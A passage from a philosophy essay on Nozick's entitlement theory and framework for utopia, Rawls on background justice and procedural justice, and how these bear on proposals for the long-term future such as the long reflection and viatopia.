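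Cohen's other objection is that the exchange can affect people who took no part in it. Step 4 is true if a share is a sum of money, because a person who stayed at home has as much money as before. But what she can do with that money depends partly on what others have. If Chamberlain buys the only field beside her village, she loses the use of it and any chance of buying it herself. Cohen counts people not yet born among those with a stake in the matter.

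Nozick raises the problem himself in a footnote, where he allows that a transfer might change a third party's options. He asks what we would say if the two parties had used their holdings in the same way without making an exchange. He seems to think that the third party would lose the same options and have no complaint, so the exchange cannot give her one. He adds that the objection does not apply to goods that people value only for themselves, such as pure experiences of pleasure, if anyone could transfer them. That is true but matters little in practice, since money, land and votes are all important because of what people can do with them. He also says he cannot understand how a third party's envy could give her a claim of justice. Cohen does not need to appeal to envy, because a person can lose power or opportunity without envying anyone.

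This objection becomes much harder to answer over time. During Chamberlain's season, a million people took part in the exchange and the others were alive to protest. A century later, almost nobody living took part, although many may live under arrangements that grew out of it. Nozick's assurance that third parties still have their legitimate shares does not apply to people born later, because they had no shares under D1. If Chamberlain's descendants own most of a city, a child born there has not lost anything she once held, but she has not agreed to anything either, and her position depends on choices she could not influence.

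A defender of Nozick can point out that every generation, under any system, inherits the results of choices it had no say in. These include benefits such as roads, medicine and savings, and Chamberlain's heirs might build a hospital. It is also hard to say that the child is worse off than she would have been. If earlier people had made very different choices, her parents might never have met, and someone else would have been born instead. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It undermines complaints that compare a person's life with the one she would otherwise have had. It does not affect the complaint, central to Rawls, that people now living deal with one another on unfair terms.

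### Rawls on fair steps that add up

Rawls (1978), in *The Basic Structure as Subject*, holds that justice applies first to a society's *basic structure*, which is the way its constitution, forms of property, economic system and family together assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Part of his reason is a problem with any theory that judges transactions one at a time. Suppose a society starts justly and everyone afterwards makes agreements that look fair. Over time, wealth and property may still collect in a few hands, and rich families can then gain much more political influence and much better opportunities for their children. The people making later agreements no longer all have a fair chance in life, even though no earlier agreement was unfair when considered alone.

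Rawls argues that agreements are fair only under certain conditions, and that fair agreements can erode those conditions even if nobody cheats. If he is right, just steps do not preserve justice the way valid steps in a proof preserve truth, unless the test for a just step includes the conditions under which people take it.

Free choices can make equal wealth unequal within one generation. In a society of a hundred families, each family starts with wealth of 100 and has one child per generation. Ten families save their returns of about 2.8 per cent a year, which doubles their wealth over the 25 years before they pass it on. The other ninety spend their returns and pass on the original 100. Nobody steals, and the ninety never become poorer in absolute terms. The table compares this society with one that takes half of everything above 100 in each inheritance and spends it on schools and courts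 for everyone.

| Generation | Wealth of a saving family, no levy | Savers' share of private wealth | Wealth of a saving family, with levy | Savers' share of private wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 200 | 18% | 150 | 14% |
| 2 | 400 | 31% | 200 | 18% |
| 3 | 800 | 47% | 250 | 22% |
| 4 | 1,600 | 64% | 300 | 25% |
| 5 | 3,200 | 78% | 350 | 28% |

Without the levy, a tenth of the families hold more than three-quarters of the wealth after five generations. With the levy, a saving family gains 50 in each generation instead of doubling its wealth. Wealth becomes unequal in the first generation either way. Without the levy, saving families would first exceed a ceiling of ten times the starting wealth in the fourth generation, and no family would ever fall below a floor of half the starting wealth.

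The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the savers had two children each and divided their estates evenly, every heir would receive 100 and no household would pull ahead. Marriage between savers and spenders would also slow the divergence, and the table ignores the possibility that the levy would discourage saving. Concluding that the ten families control anyone requires the further claim that wealth buys political influence and better opportunities, which is more plausible in some societies than others. Rawls says only that such an accumulation is likely over an extended period, and his argument requires nothing stronger.

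His remedy is a division of labour between two sets of rules. Ordinary laws, such as contract law, govern individual transactions. Other rules, including inheritance taxes and provision for education, keep background conditions fair. A house buyer need not work out how the sale will affect the national distribution of wealth, because other institutions deal with that. This answers Nozick's worry that individuals could never gather enough information to preserve a pattern.

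In later work Rawls compares such rules to the draft in professional basketball, where the weakest teams choose new players first. The draft keeps teams matched closely enough for good games without deciding who will win. Rawls likewise does not want institutions to steer holdings towards a particular distribution. He accepts whatever distribution results when people follow fair rules under fair background conditions, which is a form of procedural justice. He also does not need to know whether the society's distant origins were just, because he treats society as a continuing scheme and asks how its institutions work now.

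### Whether correction overrides legitimate choices

Nozick would object to treating the inheritance levy as mere maintenance. In the fifth generation, a saving family that has built up 600 must hand over 250 of it, though every coin came from work, saving or a gift that nobody had a right to prevent. He holds that taxing earnings from labour is on a par with forced labour, since taking the earnings of several hours' work is like making the person work those hours for someone else's purposes. He also complains that theories of distributive justice cover only who should receive things and ignore the right to give them, so that people debate a child's right to inherit but seldom her mother's right to bequeath. He calls it "individualism with a vengeance" when a principle lets people spend their shares on themselves but not on those they love.

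The Fraser Institute's *How Liberty Upsets Patterns* (2023), a chapter on the Chamberlain example, argues that patterned theories are incoherent. Such theories award people their shares and then forbid them to dispose of those shares freely, so it seems that people were never really entitled to them. This objection is effective against someone who claims that D1 gave full ownership. It is much weaker against Vallentyne's limited rights, since people can coherently own a thing subject to a known condition, as they do when they own land that others have a right to cross.

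Rawls's answer is similar. The taxes are public rules that people know about before they make their plans, and he thinks they interfere with particular transactions no more than familiar taxes do. A mother who knows the inheritance law can plan her bequest around it, and no official will cancel the bequest because he dislikes the result. But advance notice is not a complete answer, because an unjust rule can also be public and predictable. In a footnote about theories like Rawls's, Nozick says that if background institutions are not themselves the result of people's voluntary actions, the limits they impose need a justification.

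Some libertarians think that voluntary action could supply the institutions. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Later Rawls's Critique of Libertarianism* (2012) concedes that Rawls was basically right about Nozick, whose theory treats the state too much like a private association. But the essay describes a society with no single state, where competing courts arrive at a common body of law and protection agencies raise their prices slightly to pay for a basic income. Such a society might keep its background conditions fair without compulsory taxes. But this arrangement would last only as long as the agencies and their customers wanted it, and if they stopped, a person who lost the basic income would have no authority to turn to.

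Nozick's own theory also limits free exchange. He adopts a version of John Locke's proviso, which as Vallentyne interprets it means that an appropriation may not leave anyone worse off than she would have been if the thing had remained unowned. Vallentyne's statement of the theory also applies the proviso to transfers. The standard is low, since most people would be poor if they lived among unowned resources, and the ninety families in the example would probably have no complaint under it. But once Nozick allows that effects on outsiders can limit what an owner may acquire or pass on, his disagreement with Rawls is about how much protection outsiders should have. The Chamberlain story cannot settle that, because Nozick simply assumes in it that the fans' money came without conditions. He did not settle it later either, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he never responded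 to the extensive criticism of the book.

### What follows for blueprints

The argument counts heavily against an exact blueprint for a free society, and more so the longer the blueprint is supposed to last. Suppose an exact arrangement had a 99 per cent chance of surviving each year without interference, whatever had happened the year before. It would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. A planner who wants better odds must accept a looser ideal, find one that tends to restore itself, or take a growing number of decisions away from the people who live in it. Planning a sequence of conditions instead of a single permanent one doesn't help, since people can depart from the sequence just as easily. Nozick's own utopia is a framework of communities that people may leave, and it avoids prescribing one way of life partly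 for this reason.

However, if a condition is hard to keep, that is not evidence that it is bad or that what replaces it is just as good. If the people of future A freely let their welfare fall from 10 to 6, they may have lost something worth keeping, even if they wronged nobody and no one has the right to force them back.

A principle that only ranks futures, such as one that adds up welfare, does not require any particular arrangement that people's free choices could upset. Nozick's objection applies to it only if someone turns it into a rule that society must always be in the highest-ranked condition available. A person who mainly wants future generations to be able to choose freely still has reason to care about the conditions those generations live in, because people who are destitute or controlled by a few families have few options.

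## Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick describes his ideal society in the tenth and last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He had presented the material at a symposium in 1969, before he wrote the chapters on rights and property. He intends it to support the minimal state without relying on those chapters. Many people find it hard to be inspired by a state that only protects them from force, theft and fraud. Nozick replies by asking what "the best of all possible worlds" could mean for people who disagree about what is best.

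### The possible-worlds model

Nozick thinks a utopia must be the best imaginable world for each person who lives in it. Suppose a woman can create any world, with any inhabitants, by imagining it. Everyone in her world has the same power, so they may stay or leave for worlds they imagine, whose inhabitants may leave in turn. Nozick calls a world an *association* if everyone may leave it, and an "east-berlin" if some inhabitants may not. An association is *stable* if no member can imagine another association that he would rather belong to and that he believes would last.

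Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, says more simply that the members judge their world to be the best possible and would not rather be in any other. This version omits the requirement that a preferred alternative would last. Without that requirement, every real arrangement would be unstable, because a vain man can always imagine a world full of devoted servants. The requirement rules out his daydream, since the servants can imagine other worlds too and he cannot expect them to stay. But it also means that people might remain in a bad world only because they wrongly believe that nothing better would last. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, a detailed study of the chapter, says that an association kept together by this mistake is stable but not utopian.

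A tyrant who exploits everyone in his world will soon be alone, because the others can imagine the same world without him and move there. More generally, Nozick argues, an association is stable only if it contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off in an association of their own, because such a group would secede.

This condition is related to the *core*, an idea in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another. A group *blocks* a division of benefits if its members could all do better by themselves, using only what they have. The core of a game contains every division that no group can block. Suppose a farmer, a miller and a baker can produce the following amounts.

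| Who works together | Amount produced |
|---|---|
| Any one person alone | 2 |
| Miller and baker | 6 |
| Farmer and baker | 8 |
| Farmer and miller | 10 |
| All three | 12 |

If the farmer makes herself queen and takes 9 of the 12, the miller and the baker share 3. They could produce 6 without her, so they leave. Equal shares of 4 are not stable either, because the farmer and the miller would receive 8 but could produce 10 together. The only division in the core gives the farmer 6, the miller 4 and the baker 2. Each person then receives what he or she adds to the total. For example, the other two would produce 6 without the farmer, so she adds 6.

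Nozick argues that people in every stable association receive what they add, because any number of imaginable associations would compete for each member. He calls this argument intuitive and does not prove it. In the example, if all three people together produced 15, equal shares would be stable, but they could not all receive what they added, since those amounts would total 21. If they produced 11, every possible division would give some person or pair a reason to leave, so the core would be empty.

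He also admits he has not shown that any stable association exists. If a community of *n* people produced benefits worth *n*² and shared them equally, each member would receive *n*, so everybody would always prefer a larger community. But shared convictions can keep a group together even when its members could earn more elsewhere. If everyone in an association accepts equal division, its members receive equal shares, and anyone who stops accepting it can leave. The farmer and the miller might stay for 4 each because they value equality more than the extra income.

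### Wants that someone has planted

The creator of a world could cheat by imagining slaves who most want to live in exactly the world she has designed. They would never leave, because no world could be better by their own standards. Nozick therefore forbids her to describe the inhabitants in a way that logically implies they most want to live in her world, or most want to live with a certain person and obey him.

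She could evade this rule by leaving the want out of her description and giving the slaves a childhood of conditioning that will produce it. Nozick forbids that too, but only if she knows the effect will follow, since she cannot exploit an effect she is unaware of.

This rule makes the theory partly historical, because it can treat two worlds differently even if their inhabitants are now in the same condition, with identical wants and equally content to stay. It excludes a world whose creator knew what the conditioning would do, but allows one whose creator did not. Nozick's reason is partly technical. Slaves who want only one world will not attract better offers from others, so his result about shares would fail. He adds that there is an independent intuitive reason to exclude such wants, but does not say what it is.

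The rule is also narrow, because a creator may still imagine people who all accept some general principle, even one that favours her. For example, a tall woman could imagine a world in which everybody, herself included, believes that short people should serve tall ones. Nozick concedes that such a principle might be "quite atrocious" and that not all stable worlds would be desirable.

In a footnote on page 298, Nozick adds a different kind of historical condition. Many utopian writers think that people today are too badly brought up to enjoy an ideal society, and put their hopes in moulding the young. Nozick asks how different utopia's inhabitants may be from people today, and tentatively answers that "a short nice history" should connect the two. He imagines the inhabitants as our grandchildren, and thinks they should be similar enough to us that everyone would gladly accept belonging to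 one family. He jokes that apes would not begin a description of their utopia with their own evolution into something else.

He defines neither "short" nor "nice". "Short" seems to limit how much people change, and "nice" how they come to change. Future C might count as short if its rulers finished their work within two generations, but it is harder to call it nice. Nobody suffered, but the people of the first period probably would not have happily accepted their altered grandchildren as the family's natural continuation if someone had told them the truth.

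It is also unclear how the condition applies over long periods. Over a thousand years, or about forty generations, each generation might find its grandchildren familiar, while the first would find the last as strange as another species. The fortieth generation satisfies the condition if each step is judged separately, as under the rules of the entitlement theory, but fails if the whole thousand years is judged at once, even though nobody along the way did anything wrong. Nozick writes of grandchildren, so he was probably not thinking about periods this long.

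### From the model to real communities

Nobody can imagine real companions into existence, so Nozick proposes the nearest equivalent, a society of many different communities that people may found, join if the members admit them, reshape and leave. He calls this the *framework*. To show why one kind of community would not be enough, he lists several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asks readers to describe the society that would be best for all of them.

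Even if one society were best for everyone, Nozick doubts that anyone could design it in advance. A *design device* produces a single plan for people to build, while a *filter device* starts with many candidates and eliminates the poor ones. The framework is a filter device, in which people try out communities, leave or alter those they dislike, and copy those that work. They can also return to an arrangement that an earlier generation gave up, because they have records of it, whereas evolution cannot easily recover a lost mutation.

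Nozick applies the contrast to genetic engineering in a footnote that bears directly on future C. He says that many biologists treat the subject as a design problem and worry about which types of person there ought to be and who will decide. He suggests a "genetic supermarket", in which parents choose their children's traits within certain moral limits. He thinks its great virtue is that no central decision fixes what human beings will be like. The supermarket might eventually produce the same sort of people that the rulers produce in C, but millions of parents would have made the choices instead of a few officials. The children would not have chosen their traits in either case.

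Nozick divides utopians into three groups by how they want their ideal to spread. *Imperialistic* utopians are willing to force everyone into one pattern of community. *Missionary* utopians hope that everyone will adopt one pattern, but will use only persuasion. *Existential* utopians want their pattern to exist somewhere, so that people who like it can live by it. Existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly. Missionaries can support it too, because they value only willing converts, though they will not especially admire the variety it allows. Imperialists will oppose it as long as anyone disagrees with them. The conquerors in future B are imperialists by this definition.

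Nozick claims that the framework is compatible with almost every utopian vision. Fowler (1980), in *Stability and Utopia*, rejects this kind of neutrality and argues that, to the communities, the minimal state "is forcing its ideals on them". Bader reports that other critics say Nozick needs moral premises to exclude imperialists, although he had promised to do without them.

Bader replies that the framework prohibits imperialistic behaviour but not imperialistic communities. A sect that believes everyone should live by its rules may live by them itself, and its members may prefer their own community to any other, but they may not control their neighbours. Bader thinks this limit follows from the idea of utopia and needs no moral premise. A utopia must be best for each person. Everyone can in principle live in the community he prefers, but conflicting wishes about how others should live cannot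 all be satisfied.

The reply explains why the framework ignores wishes about other people's lives, but it will not satisfy somebody for whom those wishes matter most. A missionary may care more about the souls of the next village's children than about how her own village is run. Under the framework, she can live in a village run the way she wants, but she can only use persuasion to influence the next one. Bader concedes to Fowler that any set of rules governing all communities, including those of the minimal state, imposes an ideal on people who would prefer different rules.

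### A process with fixed limits

Towards the end of the chapter, Nozick imagines a reader asking what life under the framework will be like, including how large the communities will be and whether there will be cities. He says that he does not know. Nobody could believe that utopia would exist ten minutes after the framework was set up, because life would be just as it was before. He thinks the results worth speaking eloquently about would grow from many people's choices over a long time, and that only a fool or a prophet would try to describe the communities after, say, 150 years. He does not treat any stage of this process as the one at which all our desires aim. In his words, he has substituted a "utopian process" for the "utopian end state" of static theories.

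Nozick's position differs from a plan for a sequence of improving conditions. A planner who schedules welfare of 4, 5, 7 and 10 specifies what each period should contain, whereas Nozick specifies only how people may move from one period to the next. He adds that they are free to stagnate, so the process need not lead to improvement.

Nozick says the framework itself "should be fixed as voluntary", so a society could not exchange it for one that forbids certain ways of life. Its details may change, and different parts of a country may try different versions. Individuals may give up their own freedom by contract, and Nozick believes a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. But no one may make that choice for somebody else, so if every adult signed such a contract, the framework would stop operating only until their children came of age.

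A permanent rule that people may leave their communities is itself a requirement about structure, and someone must enforce it. Nozick gives this job to a central authority, which would also stop communities from invading one another and settle disputes between them. He says he has nothing special to add to the existing literature on how to control such a powerful authority. This is a serious gap for a theory about the long term, because an authority with enough power to protect everyone's right to leave could also stop everyone from leaving.

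### Leaving, and what it costs

In the model, people leave a world by imagining another, but in the framework they have to find somewhere else to live, move there and persuade the members to admit them. Nozick lists these difficulties and grants that they matter most when a community changes around its existing members. It is reasonable to tell an outsider who dislikes a community's rules not to join, but much harsher to tell a member to leave after she has made her friends there and spent much of her life contributing to the place.

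Suppose a resident's life in her community is worth 10 to her, and life in the best alternative would also be worth 10, but she would lose 3 by moving. Her neighbours can then change the rules until her life there is worth just over 7 without giving her a reason to leave. Nobody will have left, so the community will look as stable as before. As she stays longer, she would lose more by moving, so her neighbours can impose more on her.

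Nozick considers making communities compensate members who object when the rules depart from some preferred structure. A payment of 3 would cover the cost of the woman's move and restore her to her original position. He then decides that no general law is necessary, since people can ask for such compensation in the contract they sign when they join. This works well for a cautious adult whom several communities want as a member. It is less helpful to someone who did not foresee the change, and it does not help someone who grew up in the community and never signed a contract.

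Nozick finds children a harder problem. He says someone must ensure that they know about the range of alternatives in the world, but their community may think it important that they never hear of the place a hundred miles away where people enjoy great sexual freedom. He does not resolve this conflict, although the framework depends on a solution. A young woman who has never heard of another way of life will not leave for it, even if the authority protects her right to go. Nozick also forbids compulsory information programmes for adults who are choosing a community, because he considers them paternalistic, so nobody may require her to hear about the alternatives later.

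Some people also owe something to the community they want to leave. Nozick mentions a person whose neighbours paid for his education because he agreed to use his skills at home, people with family obligations, and people the community wants to punish for an offence. He says only that the principles for such cases will be complicated.

Bader finds a conflict here between two parts of the book. Suppose a man signs a contract to stay in a community for twenty years and wants to leave after five. Under the theory of rights, the others may hold him to the contract, and doing so does not count as coercion because of his past agreement. Under the theory of utopia, only his present wishes matter, so the situation is not utopian until he moves.

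People who have the right to leave a community may still have nowhere suitable to go. Nozick considers a society in which nearly everybody prefers communist communities, so no other kind can survive. A person who dislikes sharing must conform, but Nozick thinks nobody has violated that person's rights, because others have no duty to make an alternative possible. He also thinks a small community may refuse to let someone stay without sharing, though a nation should let people opt out. His reason is that people in a small community meet dissenters face to face, whereas people in a nation need not.

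One might try to reduce these problems by aiming to get as many people as possible into communities that suit them. Bader points out that this aim could require a larger state than Nozick wants, for example to lower the cost of moving. It could also justify force. If a village of a hundred people would collapse without its only doctor, making her stay would keep ninety-nine people in their ideal community at the expense of one. Anyone who thinks the doctor must be free to leave, no matter how many people would lose their community, has to appeal to the theory of rights, because the aim of matching people to communities does not protect her freedom.

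### Present willingness and past treatment

Bader's most important conclusion is that Nozick's definition of utopia is structural, not historical. A community is utopian for its members if they all prefer it to any other, even if somebody forced them to join or brainwashed them into liking it. It would also be utopian if everyone who was dissatisfied had been killed, since only the people who exist now count. A ban on leaving makes no difference as long as nobody wants to leave.

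On that reading, the last period of each of the three futures could be a utopia. Adding the conditions Nozick places on the model and on utopia's inhabitants changes this result.

| Condition | What it concerns | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody would rather belong elsewhere | The present | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Everyone is free to leave | The present | Possible | Possible | Possible |
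| Nobody planted the wants that make people stay | The past | Met | Unclear | Probably not met |
| A short, nice history connects these people with earlier ones | The past | Met if the periods are short | Not met | Doubtful |

Bader knows about the rule against planted wants but treats it as a device to keep the model from becoming trivial. The text gives him some support, since Nozick's list of ways the real world differs from the model includes communities that keep their members ignorant but not communities that manufacture their members' wants. Still, it would be odd to let rulers do to real people what a creator may not do to imaginary ones. If a slave's contentment is no evidence for a world when the world's creator planted that contentment, the contentment of the people in C is equally poor evidence for their world.

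Peter Singer complained that the framework gives too little weight to the historical circumstances in which people choose. Bader answers that this complaint assumes an external standard for judging what people want, whereas Nozick uses only their own standards. That answer seems too quick, because objecting that somebody implanted a want requires only a view about who may shape another person's wants and how, not a view about what people ought to want.

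In practice the framework would give C's victims some protection while the change was under way, because Nozick identifies it with the minimal state. If secretly altering people violates their rights, the state should stop it. That protection comes from the theory of rights, however, and it is less clear what should happen once the rulers have succeeded. At the end of the previous chapter, Nozick says one would be willing to keep an institutional structure that contains only individual rights even if it arose unjustly, after correcting particular injustices in people's holdings. He therefore seems to judge the framework chiefly by its present structure, and to use history to decide what individuals within it are owed.

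Freedom to leave also protects people less when a change affects everyone. If one community secretly altered its members, relatives and traders from other communities might notice, and a member who became suspicious could move to one of those communities. In C, the rulers altered the whole population, including themselves. A person born in the last period may be free to move anywhere, but the alteration will have shaped everyone she could join.

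## Whether a fair procedure can settle which future is good

If nobody knows in advance which future is best, perhaps the good future is simply the one people choose by a fair procedure. The future would then be good because of a historical fact, that people followed the procedure. This claim has some appeal, but Nozick never makes it. He does not say what kinds of community his framework will produce, or that they will be good whatever they turn out to be. Whether the claim could be true depends on how procedures are connected to right results, and Rawls gives the standard account of that connection.

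### Cake, trials and bets

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, the book Nozick was answering, Rawls (1999) describes three kinds of procedural justice. *Perfect procedural justice* has a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and a procedure that is certain to meet it. Suppose several people share a cake, and equal slices are fair. If the person who cuts the cake has to take the last slice, she will cut as evenly as she can, because the others will leave her the smallest.

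In *imperfect procedural justice*, there is an independent standard for the right outcome but no procedure certain to meet it. A criminal court ought to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but it can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. Rawls thinks perfect procedures are rare, if not impossible, in matters of much practical importance, so trials are the more useful comparison for politics.

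In *pure procedural justice*, there is no independent standard for a fair outcome. Rawls's example is gambling. Suppose three friends start with 100 each, bet on tosses of a fair coin, and finish with 260, 40 and 0. In itself, that division is no more or less fair than any other division of the 300. If the friends bet voluntarily, at even odds and without cheating, any final division is fair, or at least not unfair.

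Rawls insists that a pure procedure makes an outcome fair only if people actually carry it out. Any division of the 300 *could* result from fair bets, so if that possibility were enough, every division would be fair, including one produced by theft. Nozick makes the same point with his example of a thief whose victims might have given him their goods. If one of the friends used a loaded coin, the outcome would be unfair even if the final figures and the running totals after every toss were the same as in a fair game. Pure procedural justice is therefore historical, unlike the other kinds. Under those, a cake that falls on the floor and breaks into equal pieces is as fairly divided as one that somebody cut by the rule, and an innocent defendant who goes free through a clerical error still gets the right result.

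Rawls is discussing whether results are just, not whether they are good. A friend who loses everything in fair bets may be unable to feed his children, which is bad even though nobody has wronged him. So even if the gambling example shows that a procedure can make a result just, we need a further argument to show that a procedure can make a future good. Rawls also relies on pure procedures only where background conditions are fair.

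### Two tests

Several writers on the long-term future recommend a process instead of describing a good outcome. They often leave unclear whether they value the process for its results, value it for itself, or think it determines which results are good. Two questions help separate these views. Would the writer call the same future good if people had reached it without the process (the *bypass test*)? Would the writer accept as good whatever the process produced (the *acceptance test*)?

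| Role of the process | Is the same future good without it? | Is whatever it produces good? |
|---|---|---|
| A fallible means, like a trial | Yes | No |
| An infallible means, like the rule for cutting cake | Yes | Yes |
| Part of the good | Yes, but less good | No |
| What settles the matter, like fair bets | Not on this ground | Yes |

The acceptance test is not enough by itself, because people can accept every result of a procedure only because they think it never fails. They would then be just as happy with the same result from another source. "Accept" must also mean more than "obey". A prison officer may accept a court's authority and carry out a sentence that she believes is mistaken.

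Comparing futures A and C is one way to apply the bypass test, since C reaches A's levels of welfare without A's discussion. Whether that discussion adds value is a separate question from whether any of these writers thinks it does.

### The long reflection

The *long reflection* is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from extinction, would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes it as a time to consider which vision of humanity would be "the best realization of our potential" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*). The phrase suggests that one vision may already be best, and that people would be trying to find out which.

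*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects earlier interviews in which MacAskill described the idea. In one he imagines ten billion people debating these matters for 10,000 years, and in another he suggests a million years. He calls the long reflection an "instrumental state" and defends its length by comparing it with the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation could last a billion years, 10,000 years would be a thousandth of one per cent of that. He treats the time as a sacrifice small enough to be worth making. Someone who thought the debate was a large part of what made the future good would have less need to justify its length.

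MacAskill also considers giving each of ten billion people an equal part of the universe and letting them trade, a simpler procedure that sounds fair. He expects the outcome to be pretty good but doubts that it would be the best, because many of the owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one. This clearly answers the acceptance test, since he judges the procedure by a standard outside it, as one would judge a trial. His answer is less clear if there is no correct view. He hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the truth, and says that if they did not, he would be more suspicious of the idea that there is one. He also suggests that people who could not resolve some basic disagreements might compromise, with part of civilisation pursuing art and flourishing and another part pursuing bliss. Without an independent standard, a fair compromise might settle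 the matter as fair bets do, although he may mean it only as a hedge against error.

In the interviews, MacAskill also considers a version of the bypass test, in which people tell very capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He calls this "quite a reckless thing to do", because it would not keep humanity's options open. He would prefer the systems to offer arguments and leave the judgement to people, though he allows that people might gradually hand over more of the decisions. This concession suggests that he is worried about mistakes, rather than that he thinks human judgement is what makes a future good.

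In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib ask what would happen if an AI system carried out the reflection and reached conclusions that most people rejected. Society could force everyone to obey the conclusions, or the system could defend them in public like anyone else and might persuade few people. The same choice would arise if human philosophers did the reflecting. Reflection may give people strong evidence about which future is best, but that evidence does not entitle anyone to impose that future on those who remain unconvinced.

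Their other objection is about what people would do in the meantime. At 3 per cent annual growth, an economy becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years. To finish thinking before changes on that scale began, society would have to stop the growth and perhaps ban settlement in space. Like Nozick's patterns, such a pause would need continual enforcement, because any group that wanted to begin sooner could upset it. A long reflection would therefore itself be part of the future, since hundreds of generations would live under its rules, and they might reasonably ask whether those rules were legitimate.

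### Viatopia and *Better Futures*

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents the long reflection as one version of a *viatopia*, which MacAskill uses to mean a temporary position from which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. The essay compares it to high ground, which lost travellers should climb even if they don't know where they should go. Its provisional list of conditions includes a low risk of catastrophe, many open options, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

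Goldstein and Salib quote a more exact definition from one of the essay's notes, under which a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. *Expected value* is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it and a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth nothing qualifies because its expected value is 60, while a society certain to reach 45 falls short of the required 50.

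By these tests, viatopia is a means, and a society counts as one because of where it is likely to go. If people reached a near-best future by luck, without passing through a viatopia, it would still be near-best. A viatopia can also turn out badly, as the first society does in four cases out of ten. The definition does not restrict how a society becomes a viatopia, so the conquerors in future B could set up excellent public debate once the fighting was over, and the rulers in C could secretly make everyone more thoughtful. The essay does warn against designing a utopia, but mainly because earlier generations were confident in ideals that were wrong, and C's rulers might reply that this does not apply to their ideals.

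In a footnote in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill says he does not discuss whether a great future "intrinsically requires" a good process, such as a just or legitimate one, as well as a good outcome. He also says that producing good outcomes is only one part of morality, and that he does not think people should maximise the good whatever the means.

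The essays nevertheless rely on measures that don't refer to process. A "near-best" future has at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching such a future to sailing to an island, which is easier if the island is large, the navigation is good, and the crew can send out several boats. In this comparison, a ship blown to the island by a storm has reached it just as surely as one steered there by a skilled navigator.

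In another footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that people with the correct moral view might get their way by force. They set it aside because they see no reason why such people would be more likely to win. That is a good reason not to count on force, but someone who thought legitimacy was part of what makes a future good would object to force even if the right side were certain to win. MacAskill has said that he is not discussing this objection, so it would be unfair to conclude that he rejects it.

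### Two views called long-term liberalism

Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, argues that freedom should be a central goal of institutions and policy, especially the freedom people will have in the long run. By freedom he means having options one can actually take. Freedom has *telic* value if it is good for people to have more of it, which gives us a reason to promote it. It has *deontic* value if people are owed respect because they set their own ends, so interfering with them can be wrong even when it would benefit them.

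Schmidt defends freedom mostly by its effects. People's wants change in ways they do not foresee, and having many options helps them whatever they come to want, much as money does. Societies also learn from one another's experiments. Later generations will probably know more than the present one, so it is wise to leave them room to act on their knowledge. Towards the end, he says he has considered only freedom's instrumental value. But he also thinks that protecting future people's freedom partly captures the idea that each generation should respect the sovereignty of the next, and he assumes some duties of respect in his argument.

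Schmidt supports some limits on what people may freely choose now, for example to reduce climate change, because they protect people's freedom later. In the telic part of his view, he ranks outcomes by adding up everyone's freedom, giving more weight to gains for people who have little of it. This is an end-state principle in Nozick's classification, with freedom in place of income. It has trouble ranking future C below A, because people in C may have just as many options after the secret alteration as people in A. They lose the option of refusing the alteration, but one lost option hardly affects a total that covers centuries. Schmidt's duties of respect would count more heavily against C's rulers, but these duties concern how people should act, not how good outcomes are.

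Goldstein and Salib use the same name for a different view, that markets and democracy should govern the far future. They separate which outcomes are best from which institutions are best, and discuss only institutions. They favour liberal institutions because of their effects. For example, prices draw out knowledge that workers and customers could not put into words, and elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed.

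Goldstein and Salib test viatopia with an imaginary choice. A small group with good morals could try to seize power and end democracy, with a 20 per cent chance of success. If the coup succeeded, society would achieve 50 per cent of the greatest possible value, and if it failed, nothing. Keeping liberal institutions would certainly achieve 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it offers the only chance of a formal viatopia, and they are unsure which strategy a supporter of viatopia should choose. They prefer the liberal one because it produces more value on average.

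*Liberalism Forever* defends liberal institutions as a means to a good future. If the coup had more than a 90 per cent chance of success, its expected value would exceed 45 per cent, and it would be the better strategy by the criterion that Goldstein and Salib state. In another case they mention, liberal institutions would achieve only 15 per cent, and the coup would need only a 30 per cent chance of success to match them. They can reasonably doubt that any real coup would have such good odds or such moral leaders, but these doubts concern how well the coup would work.

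### The dilemma

None of these writers clearly treats a process the way Rawls treats fair bets, and there is good reason to be wary of doing so. In a hypothetical future D, everyone discusses the options openly and votes fairly. They choose a plan that takes welfare from 4 to 5, then down to 2 and finally to 1, for a total of 12 against A's 26. If a fair procedure settles which future is good, D is as good as A. The voters could not have made a mistake, because there would be no standard by which to judge their choice mistaken. Even the people of the last period, who live at 1 and regret the decision, would be wrong to call it bad.

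They could hold another vote and condemn the plan, but then a defender of pure procedure must say which vote counts. Politics has no last vote to settle this, unlike the friends' gambling, which ends with a last bet, after which they go home with whatever they have. If every vote settles the matter for its own time, the same plan is good in the second period and bad in the fourth. The friends also all agreed to the bets whose results they had to live with, whereas the people of D's fourth period took no part in the vote that ruined them.

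The obvious way to avoid these results is to judge the procedure by an outside standard, such as welfare, which makes D worse than A. But that standard ranks the futures without reference to voting, and it ranks A and C equally. The procedure then matters only because it helps people find or reach a future that is good for other reasons.

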